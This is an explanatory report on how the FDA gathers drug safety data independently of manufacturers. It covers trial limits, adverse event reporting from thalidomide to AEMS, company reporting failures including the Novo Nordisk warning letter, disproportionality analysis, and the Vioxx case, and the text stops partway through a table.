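# FDA Sentinel and adverse event reporting as sources of drug safety data independent of manufacturers

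## What the FDA knows about a drug, and from whom

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and monitors them for harm once they are on sale. Two of its monitoring tools draw on data other than the companies' own studies. One is a database of adverse event reports, which patients, clinicians and companies submit when someone comes to harm while taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The other is the Sentinel System, a network through which the FDA runs its own safety studies on data held by insurers and health systems. Both matter because when the FDA approves a new drug, most of what anyone knows about it comes from the company that wants to sell it.

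### Who tests a drug before approval

The company that holds a drug's approval, called the sponsor, is legally responsible for the drug. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company must first test its drug and then send the evidence to the agency's drug center, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review it. The center does a limited amount of research but "doesn't actually test drugs itself."

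Sponsors pay for trials and also oversee them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General responsibilities of sponsors* (2016), they select the investigators, the doctors who treat and observe the patients, and ensure that the trial is monitored. Another provision of the Code allows a sponsor to transfer its duties to a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for hire.

A new drug application generally includes tabulations of patient data and the case report forms, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* (2021). FDA reviewers can therefore redo the sponsor's analysis, and the agency acknowledges that it and sponsors sometimes interpret the same data differently. But reviewers cannot analyze events that no investigator recorded or trials that nobody ran.

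Drug companies pay for nearly all of this research. They funded all 142 trials behind the approvals of the 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs examined in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) counted all registered studies of each new drug, including those that played no part in its approval. Industry sponsored 80.4% of the studies of drugs from 2024, against 44.6% for drugs from 2016. Part of that rise may be because university researchers have had eight more years to start studies of the 2016 drugs. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, sponsored 0.3% of the studies of the 2024 drugs.

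### Why trials miss rare harms

The FDA generally expects two well-designed trials, so that a chance result in one does not get an ineffective drug approved. It will accept a single trial, especially for a rare disease, and 69.4% of the 2024 approvals rested on one (Narayan et al.).

Those trials are small compared with the population that will take the drug. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined pivotal trials, the ones FDA reviewers treated as the basis for a decision. For uses that the agency approved in 2015–2017, the median number of patients across all the pivotal trials was 816, and the median number taking the new drug was 523. Drugs that went through one of the FDA's special programs for serious diseases had a median of 404 patients in all, compared with 1,740 for other drugs. The median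 trial lasted 24 weeks.

Sponsors pool safety data from pivotal trials and their other studies, but the total number of patients is still modest. For long-term treatment of a disease that is not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The numbers are usually smaller for life-threatening diseases.

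Clinical trials can miss a side effect entirely if it is rare enough, and how rare depends on the number of patients. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of the people who take it. Each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all *n* patients in the trials avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no case satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

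In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use this "rule of three", since some took a run of operations without a disaster as proof that there was no risk. The value 3/*n* is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the data, and the formula works when *n* is above 30. The table applies it to the figures above. The last column gives the chance that a harm striking 1 patient in 1,000 would not appear at all.

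| Patients who took the drug, none of them harmed | True rate could still be as high as | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (FDA's figure for one year's use) | 1 in 33 | 90% |
| 523 (median in pivotal trials, 2015–2017) | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| 1,500 (FDA's figure for all patients) | 1 in 500 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A company can test its drug on 3,000 people, see no liver failure, and still be unable to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a thousand cases if a million people took the drug. The first row is worrying for drugs that people take for years, because a harm that takes twelve months to develop can appear only in the hundred or so patients who stayed on the drug that long.

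Even a case or two of liver failure would be weak evidence against a drug, because people who take no drug also get liver failure. A drug's effect on common illnesses is harder still to detect. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a new drug raises the figure to 15. A six-month trial with 500 patients in each group would have, on average, between two and three heart attacks on the placebo and about four on the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

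The people who take a drug after approval, and the uses doctors find for it, may also differ from those in the clinical trials, according to Duke University's *Implementation of Signal Detection Capabilities in the Sentinel System* (2018), a discussion guide for an FDA workshop. The FDA told companies in 2005 that it expects some risks of even a rigorously tested drug to become apparent only after tens of thousands or millions of people have used it.

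### What remains after approval

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA learns more about it partly from further studies by the sponsor. Some are new trials, which the FDA requires, for example, when it has approved a drug early based on a laboratory measure that probably predicts a benefit. A trial that assigns the drug at random is the best way to learn whether the drug causes a harm, but it is slow and expensive, and it must be very large to detect a rare harm.

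Spontaneous reports are the second source. A patient or clinician who suspects a drug can write to the FDA directly or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. Since March 2026 the reports have gone into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced the FAERS database. They can reveal an unusual illness that no trial was large enough to catch, and they cover everyone who takes the drug, including people whom trials leave out. The FDA warns that it has not verified the reports and that they cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs. Many events go unreported, and some are reported twice, by the patient and by the company. The FDA also notes that publicity affects whether people report an event, so a rise in reports may follow a news story and have nothing to do with the drug.

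The third source is records kept for other purposes. Claims data are the records insurers keep to pay bills, and they cover every prescription, visit and hospital stay billed to the insurer. Electronic health records are clinicians' own files, and they hold test results and notes that claims data lack. According to FDA slides on Sentinel, the agency's early spending on data about drugs already on sale went mostly to claims, and clinical data from health records came later. Neither kind of record depends on anyone suspecting the drug. If a patient fills a prescription in March and enters the hospital with a bleeding stomach in May, both facts are in the insurer's files even if no doctor connects them.

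Suppose a new painkiller has been on sale for a year and the FDA has received 60 reports of stomach bleeding in people taking it. Sixty cases among 20,000 users would suggest a much higher risk than 60 among two million, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug. Insurance claims data supply this denominator, because insurers know who filled a prescription, at what dose and for how long.

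Now suppose the insurers' records cover 20,000 people on the new painkiller, 60 of whom had a bleed, and 20,000 on an older one, 40 of whom did. The new drug looks half again as dangerous. But its maker had promoted it as gentle on the stomach, so doctors tended to give it to patients who had already had an ulcer:

| | New painkiller | Older painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a past ulcer | 50 bleeds in 10,000 | 25 bleeds in 5,000 |
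| Patients without one | 10 bleeds in 10,000 | 15 bleeds in 15,000 |
| All patients | 60 bleeds in 20,000 | 40 bleeds in 20,000 |

Whichever drug they took, 5 in 1,000 people with a past ulcer bled, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The two painkillers are equally risky. The difference in the bottom row arises entirely because a larger share of one drug's users had a past ulcer, a distortion called confounding. A trial avoids it by assigning the drugs at random, which spreads the ulcer patients roughly evenly between the groups. Someone working from claims has to find the ulcers in the records and adjust for them, but an ulcer that a patient treated only with supermarket antacids leaves no claim.

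### Four questions about independence

A source of drug safety data can be independent of the manufacturer in some respects but not others. At least four matter: who records the event, who chooses the question, who does the analysis, and who pays.

In a common arrangement, the FDA uses a power Congress gave it in 2007 to order the maker of a new painkiller to study stomach bleeding in insurance records. Hospitals and pharmacies recorded the bleeds and prescriptions to get paid, so the company had no part in creating the raw data. The FDA chooses the question, and the company pays for the analysis, which it does itself or hires a firm to do.

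The study is independent on the first two counts and dependent on the last two, and the painkiller figures show why this matters. An analyst who compares all patients will report that the new drug raises the risk by half, but separating out the ulcer patients removes the difference. The second analysis is correct here, and it is also the one the drug's maker would prefer. With other numbers, the correct adjustment could go against the company, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot easily tell which adjustments the analyst tried and dropped.

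In an ordinary trial, the sponsor picks the investigators who record events, largely picks the question, and pays for the trial, but the FDA can rerun the analysis from the patient data. With a spontaneous report, who records the event depends on how the report reaches the FDA. A doctor who writes to the agency records the event herself, but if she telephones the company, the company writes up the case.

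Independent data are also not necessarily more accurate. A sponsor's large randomized trial can be better evidence of a drug's harms than a claims-data study that the FDA designs, runs and pays for, because the trial deals with confounding and the claims study may not. Narayan and colleagues point to research in which industry-sponsored trials were more likely to favor the sponsor's product, which is a reason to want a second source.

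## Adverse event reports since the 1960s

Because of thalidomide, drug companies have had to report harm from their drugs to the FDA since the 1960s. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. At the end of 1960 a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients whose hands and feet had gone numb after taking it for a long time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling an American company's application to sell the drug, read his letter and asked the company for more proof of safety. She had still not approved it in November 1961, when Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month. It had harmed some 10,000 children, few of them in the United States.

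Grünenthal had been hearing from doctors since 1959 about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, but the public warnings came from Florence and Lenz. The 1962 Kefauver–Harris Amendments, best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works, also required them to keep records of what happens to patients once a drug is on sale and to report it to the FDA. Congress put no such duty on doctors or patients, whose reports are still voluntary.

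The FDA's first computerized database of reports, the Spontaneous Reporting System, holds cases from 1969 on. In 1993 the agency launched MedWatch, which gave doctors and nurses a short form they could send straight to the FDA. According to *Serious adverse drug events reported to the Food and Drug Administration, 1998-2005* (2007), the Adverse Event Reporting System (AERS) became the database in 1998, and the number of serious events reported in the United States rose from 34,966 that year to 89,842 in 2005. The FDA moved the data to FAERS in September 2012 and to AEMS on March 11, 2026 (FDA, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*). Patients did not get their own MedWatch form until June 2013, and RAPS (2015), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, pointed out that they could send it only by mail or fax.

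Before AEMS, the FDA ran seven separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. Together they received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. At the launch, the agency promised to publish data in real time instead of quarterly. For drugs, it had already begun publishing FAERS data daily in August 2025, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data* (2025).

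### One report, from the patient to the database

On December 9, 2024, someone taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, reported suicidal thoughts to the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk. FDA inspectors later traced how the company handled the report, and the agency described this in a warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026).

Novo Nordisk had hired contractors to run the call center that took adverse event reports. Under its written procedure, the company would forward a report quickly only if it had an identifiable person reporting, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Staff also have to decide whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* defines serious events as deaths, threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects,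 and unexpected events as those that the drug's label does not mention.

A company must report a serious and unexpected adverse event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. This applies to events in any country, even if nobody blames the drug. Companies can report other events in periodic batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

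The next step at Novo Nordisk was medical review, which most serious cases were supposed to enter by day 9 and leave by day 10 under the company's procedure. The report of suicidal thoughts entered review on December 16, within the limit, but had not been reviewed when the legal deadline passed on December 24. FDA inspectors found the case during a visit that began on January 13. The company reviewed it on February 3 and sent it to the agency on February 5, 58 days after first hearing of it.

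A company must also investigate each 15-day report, for example by asking whoever reported the event for missing details. Each event in the FDA's database has a standard term from a medical dictionary, so a search finds "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" together.

Regulators in other countries also use the 15-day limit. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities, found it to be the most uniform rule for monitoring drugs on sale. In China, a company must also notify the regulator within 24 hours of any death its drug may have caused, then send the full report within 15 days.

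### Who sends the reports

Patients can bypass the manufacturer by sending the MedWatch form to the FDA, but few people do. The FDA published counts by reporting route in *Reports Received and Reports Entered into AERS by Year* (2008) and *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015). In the table, "direct" means that a patient or clinician sent the report to the agency, and the shares are calculated from the FDA's counts.

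| Year | All reports received | Direct | From companies, 15-day | From companies, other | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 278,229 | 16,188 | 81,609 | 180,432 | 5.8% |
| 2004 | 422,930 | 21,655 | 162,007 | 239,268 | 5.1% |
| 2009 | 580,812 | 34,165 | 330,383 | 216,264 | 5.9% |
| 2014 | 1,289,133 | 34,246 | 746,584 | 508,303 | 2.7% |

Companies sent about 97% of the reports in 2014. The total had more than doubled in five years, while the number of reports sent directly to the FDA had hardly changed. Gerald Dal Pan, who directed drug safety surveillance at the FDA, told an industry conference that companies accounted for most of the growth and that nobody knew exactly why, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*.

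The volume has grown since. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) gives a total of 32.8 million drug reports, with an annual peak of 2.36 million in 2022, based on summary figures downloaded the day AEMS opened. The split between companies and the public may have shifted, but direct reports would have had to quadruple from their 2014 level, to about 137,000, to regain their 1999 share.

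The 2.7% somewhat understates the role of the American public, because the total includes reports from abroad, which companies have to forward. Foreign reports make up 31.6% of the database. If their share was the same in 2014, about 4% of American reports were direct. Paul Ma of the University of Minnesota gave a similar figure for 2013 in an interview for *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), roughly 30,000 direct reports out of 640,000.

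The AEMS dashboard attributes 48.8% of reports to health professionals and 48% to consumers, but these percentages don't show how many reports came through manufacturers. The FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015) defines the reporter as whoever first told the FDA or the company, so the person who contacted Novo Nordisk in December 2024 would count as a consumer. Lakhan suggests that the dashboard puts company submissions in the health professional category, but under the FDA's definition they should appear in both categories.

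The FDA chooses what to look for in the database and does its own analysis, but companies have written most of the reports it analyzes. For these reports, the patient or doctor supplies the facts, and company staff decide which of them to record, whether the event is serious, and when the reporting period began. The FDA can check these decisions only by sending inspectors to read the company's files.

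In Britain, doctors and other health professionals report to the regulator much more often. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* looked at 17,897 reports on three classes of diabetes drug, filed in Britain and Canada between 2014 and 2023. Health professionals submitted 69% of the British reports, while companies submitted 55% of the Canadian ones. Patients directly submitted 7% of reports in Britain and 4% in Canada.

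### Incomplete and late reports

Company reports tend to contain less information than direct ones. Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2016), in *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports*, examined about 847,000 reports that the FDA received in the year to March 2014. They counted a report as reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. By that low standard, 85% of serious reports sent directly to the FDA were complete, compared with 49.4% of those from companies, according to Pharmafile. The patient's age was missing from 36% of reports and the event date from 44%. At four companies, 15% or fewer were complete, according to Drug Topics.

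Age matters when judging a case, because a heart attack at 85 is much weaker evidence against a drug than one at 30. When AEMS opened, 38.5% of its reports gave no age. The British and Canadian study, which used a longer checklist, also found that company reports were less complete. In Canada, company reports were 57% complete on average, compared with 82% for reports from patients and health professionals. In Britain, the figures were 69% for companies and 80% to 82% for the others.

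Part of the gap may not be the companies' fault. Someone who fills in a government form probably has the details to hand, while a company also has to deal with remarks that doctors make to its sales representatives. But this would not explain why four companies did so much worse than the rest. A company's own procedures can also lead to reports that lack detail. Novo Nordisk, for example, did not require staff to follow up if the person reporting was not a health professional and had not agreed to further contact, although US rules do not require that consent.

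Some reports also arrive late. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, compared the date the company received each report with the date it reached the FDA for 1.6 million 15-day reports sent between 2004 and June 2014. Companies missed the 15-day deadline for 160,383 of them (9.94%). About 40,500 of the late reports concerned deaths. Almost 40,000 reports took more than six months to reach the FDA.

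Ma and Marinovic found that companies were slightly slower to report deaths than other events. About 88% of death reports arrived on time, compared with 90% of other reports, and almost 6% of death reports took longer than 90 days, compared with 4% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other drugs the patient was taking, who had told the company about the event, and whether the company filed on paper.

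At least part of this may have an innocent explanation, since companies may take longer to verify a death. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that the rules allow no extra time for verification. A researcher at Tufts University told BioPharma Dive that speed should not come before accuracy. China's approach, which requires a quick notice followed by a full report, would avoid having to choose between the two.

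The true delays are probably worse than the study shows, because companies themselves record when they received a report and can enter a later date. A company can also avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious. According to Andrews, the FDA has sent letters complaining of both practices. The study also could not include reports that never arrived. The researchers proposed that the FDA encourage doctors and patients to report directly to the agency.

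### What happens to companies that do not report

The FDA inspected Novo Nordisk's American subsidiary in January and February 2025 and sent it a warning letter on March 5, 2026. The delayed report of suicidal thoughts was one of several failures, and other reports reached the agency only after inspectors raised them.

The company's procedure let staff reject a report if the person making it thought the drug was not to blame. A patient taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs, was disabled by a stroke and told the company that the drug was unrelated, so staff rejected the report. The company's own analysis had found that this exclusion was consistent with regulations abroad but not with American ones. The American rule covers every event because a patient cannot know what caused a stroke, and only someone who sees all the reports can find a pattern.

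Staff also rejected a report that a man taking semaglutide had died because they said nothing identified the patient, but FDA inspectors found the identifying details in the company's source documents. In another case, a doctor told a company representative that a patient on semaglutide had become depressed and died by suicide. The company had no record of trying to learn more, and the FDA wrote that it had still not received the case when it sent the letter.

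Novo Nordisk had discovered in April 2024 that it was wrongly rejecting reports. It closed its internal investigation that December without confirming that it had sent the missing reports to the FDA, and the faulty definition was still in its procedure. The company has since said that it revised its procedures, reviewed old cases and plans to replace contract call-center agents with its own health professionals. The FDA called its responses inadequate because they lacked detail. Novo Nordisk (2026) said in a statement that it would continue to address the agency's observations. HealthDay's *FDA Warns Novo Nordisk Broke Safety Reporting Rules* (2026) notes the agency's caution that the letter does not mean the drugs caused the deaths.

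A warning letter carries no fine. Prosecutors can seek heavy penalties, but they have usually had to find more than late reports. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*. Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published Ma's study, said in 2015 that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missed deadlines alone. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* quotes her blaming the delays on the "lack of consequences."

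The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report adverse events. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, urged the agency to make an example of a couple of the worst offenders. But withdrawing Ozempic over a reporting violation would also hurt the patients who need it, so the threat is hard to believe.

### Looking for a signal

The FDA receives around two million drug reports each year, so its staff need a way to decide which to read closely. A single striking case can be enough if the illness is very rare in people who take no drug. For more common illnesses, analysts look for a safety signal, which is information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm and strong enough to be worth investigating. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to screen the database every two weeks and post any new signals each quarter. In 2016 Congress dropped the two-week interval. A posted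 signal means only that the FDA is investigating, though most of those from 2008 to 2019 ended in some regulatory action, usually a label change, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*.

Without a count of users to divide by, analysts ask instead whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

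PRR = (share of the drug's reports that name the event) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that name it)

Suppose the FDA has 1,000 reports on a drug and 20 of them (2%) mention liver failure. Among 200,000 reports on other drugs, 500 (0.25%) mention it. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio of 2 or more is worth investigating if it is based on at least three reports. With only one or two, a ratio can be very large by chance, so the FDA's software uses a more elaborate version that pulls ratios based on few reports back toward 1.

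The method's weakness is that both shares depend on who decides to report. The drug's real effect on the liver is the same in each row below.

| What happens | Liver failure in the drug's reports | Liver failure in other drugs' reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 200,000 | 8.0 |
| Press coverage brings 60 more reports of liver failure | 80 of 1,060 | 500 of 200,000 | 30.2 |
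| Ten of the original 20 turn out to be duplicates | 10 of 990 | 500 of 200,000 | 4.0 |
| The company phones its patients and logs 9,000 minor complaints | 20 of 10,000 | 500 of 200,000 | 0.8 |
| Lawsuits over another drug bring 3,500 reports of liver failure | 20 of 1,000 | 4,000 of 203,500 | 1.0 |

Press coverage is the best known of these problems, but a new drug can also attract a surge of reports because doctors are watching it. The FDA had to consider this possibility when it received many reports of bleeding with the blood thinner dabigatran after 2010. The last two rows are more worrying because they show a real signal disappearing. The company in the fourth row did nothing wrong by asking its patients how they were and reporting their answers, as the rules require, but the liver cases are now a small share of a very large number of reports.

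Lawsuits visibly affect the number of reports. Ranitidine (Zantac), a heartburn drug that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for their cancers, has 356,186 reports in Lakhan's count, compared with 257,744 for amlodipine, one of the most widely prescribed blood pressure drugs.

Late reports also delay signals. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimated how much sooner the statistics would have flagged several known harms if every report had reached the FDA 15 days after the patient fell ill. For the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, the PRR would have produced a signal within a month of the drug's release instead of after five to seven months. Companies were responsible for only part of those delays, which include the time patients and doctors took to report.

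Most harms are never reported. Estimates of the share reported range from about 1% to 15% for particular reactions, and *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an article by drug safety researchers in The Scientist, puts the overall share at about 10%. If people reported one event in ten for every drug and every illness, the PRR would be the same as if they reported every event, because the common factor would cancel out. Publicity and lawsuits change the PRR because they make people more likely to report some events than others.

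To measure underreporting, researchers need to know how many cases there should have been. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) estimated this for known side effects of statins, biologic drugs and drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose. It divided the number of reports in FAERS by an estimate of how many people used each drug, taken from surveys of medical visits. If a reaction is known to affect 1 user in 1,000 and a million people take the drug, there should be about 1,000 cases, so 100 reports would mean that about a tenth were reported. This method works only when a reaction's true rate is already known, so it can't estimate what fraction of cases is missing for new harms, which the database exists to find.

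### What public access does and does not correct

Anyone can now look up a drug in AEMS and see reports soon after the FDA receives them. Lakhan described 32.8 million of them on the day the system opened, without the database work that the quarterly files used to require. Outsiders can also use the reports to check on companies, because the reports show what a company left blank and when it filed. The studies by Moore and Ma used this information to show that company reports were often incomplete or late.

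A report that a company rejects never appears in the public database, so searching it could not have revealed that a patient who had a stroke on liraglutide was missing. The FDA found such cases by comparing Novo Nordisk's internal files with what the company had submitted, which only an inspector has the power to do.

Faster publication also makes it easier to misread the reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination cited raw death counts from the government's vaccine database, which is now part of AEMS, as proof that vaccines were killing thousands of people. In a national survey in August 2022, only about one in four American adults understood that a report of a death after vaccination does not show that the vaccine caused it. The database carried warnings about this at the time. The FDA has published similar warnings with AEMS, but new users may not come across them,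 according to The Scientist.

Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objects to releasing reports before agency staff have vetted them. "Adverse event reporting should not be a crowdsourcing proposition," he told Al-Faruque (2026) in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, it was also unclear how the agency would check the credibility of reports it publishes in real time. But the public files had always included unverified cases, so Pitts's objection also applies, less strongly, to the old quarterly releases.

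Researchers can misuse the data as well. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a sharp rise in published papers that search public databases for signals, and warns against reading too much into them. AEMS has no built-in tool for calculating a PRR, so researchers must calculate it themselves, and the result will be inflated if they don't remove duplicate reports.

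The hardest gap to fill is the number of people taking a drug. According to The Scientist, the United States has no single record of who takes what, and the information is scattered among insurers, health systems and the companies that manage prescription benefits.

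## Vioxx, Avandia and the law of 2007

Spontaneous reports are least useful for harms that are already common. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller has little reason to blame the painkiller, and the FDA cannot tell from such reports whether heart attacks are more frequent than expected. The agency approved two drugs in May 1999 that posed this problem. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx for arthritis pain, and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone as Avandia for diabetes. The arguments over them helped persuade Congress that the FDA needed its own way to look for harm.

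### Merck's trial and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 produces substances that cause pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump into clots. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2, so Merck expected it to relieve pain with fewer ulcers. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004), the FDA's testimony to a Senate committee, reports that about 5,000 patients took Vioxx before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

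Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis were assigned to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and followed for a median of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen.

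Heart attacks, unlike the stomach problems, were more common on Vioxx, affecting 0.4% of patients compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The paper gave this as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen, although it had reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen. Reported the same way as the stomach results, the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx was four to five times that on naproxen. Berman (2021), a severe critic of Merck, argues in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the switch hid the size of the problem.

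The paper's explanation was that naproxen had protected its users from heart attacks. This made some biological sense, because naproxen, like aspirin, blocks COX-1 and so makes platelets less likely to clot. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. VIGOR could not test the idea because it had no placebo group. Kweder defended this design, saying that patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not be left without pain relief. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA in February 2001, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory.

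The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. Five years later, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, described the effect of the omission. The figures below come from their *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
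|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| All, with the missing three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Those with no heart condition calling for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| The same patients, with the missing three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The last two rows matter more than the first two. The paper had reassured doctors that the difference was significant only because of the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts and were not. The three heart attacks missing from the paper were all in the other 96%. A memorandum that lawyers obtained by subpoena showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication.

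The journal's editors first learned of the extra cases in 2001, when the FDA released updated data. The agency could release them because sponsors must give it their patient data, whereas the journal's reviewers had seen only what the authors sent. But the FDA was slow to act, and did not change the label until April 2002, seventeen months after the paper appeared. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, complained that the information was not in the label's "Warnings" section and that doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before.

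### The trial that ended sales

After 2002 the FDA looked mainly to Merck's other trials for an answer. One of them, APPROVe, was testing whether Vioxx prevented polyps in the colon, which would have given the company a new use to sell it for. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 patients who took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day, the ordinary long-term dose, or a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19–3.11).

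Naproxen could not explain this result, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck told the FDA on September 28, 2004, that it would withdraw Vioxx, and announced the worldwide withdrawal two days later. By then, US pharmacies had filled about 107 million prescriptions for the drug.

Merck had paid for APPROVe, chosen its main question and held its data. The evidence that ended the sale of Vioxx therefore depended heavily on the manufacturer, though outside committees judged the events and monitored safety. Kweder claimed some credit for the FDA, which had insisted that Merck's long trials track heart problems. That is fair, but the evidence came more than five years after approval, from a trial meant to find new customers for the drug.

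Merck also pointed out that the two APPROVe groups had similar rates for the first 18 months. Company officials said they saw no sign of heart problems in patients who had taken Vioxx for less time than that, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. If that was right, the drug had been safe for most users, who took it for shorter periods. But the investigators devised the analysis that produced the 18-month pattern after seeing the data, and a trial with 72 events has too few in its early months to rule out a risk.

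### The Kaiser Permanente study

Graham had begun looking for an answer in 2001, without relying on Merck. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that treats and insures about six million people in California, using its electronic records of members' prescriptions, hospital admissions and laboratory results, along with the state's death records. The FDA partly funded the work. Graham, Wayne Ray of Vanderbilt University and researchers at Kaiser published the results in the *Lancet* in 2005 as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*.

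The researchers started with 1.39 million members who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, the researchers picked up to four controls of the same age, sex and region who were in the plan on the same date without having had such an event. They then compared what cases and controls were taking on that date. A drug that causes heart attacks should turn up more often among the cases.

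The main comparison was with celecoxib (Celebrex), another COX-2 drug made by Pfizer. This was a sensible choice. Doctors gave both drugs to similar patients, typically older ones with delicate stomachs, whereas someone on ibuprofen might be younger and healthier. Sixty-eight cases and 196 controls were taking Vioxx, and 126 cases and 491 controls were taking celecoxib. The odds ratio is the number of cases per control on one drug divided by the same figure for the other:

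(68 ÷ 196) ÷ (126 ÷ 491) ≈ 1.35

Accounting for the matching lowers this slightly, to 1.32. But the celecoxib users had more heart disease to begin with, and adjusting for their medical history raised the ratio to 1.59. The correct adjustment made Merck's drug look riskier here, whereas it cleared the new drug in the painkiller example in this report's first section.

| Drug being taken | Odds ratio compared with celecoxib (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio compared with people who had stopped such painkillers |
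|---|---|---|
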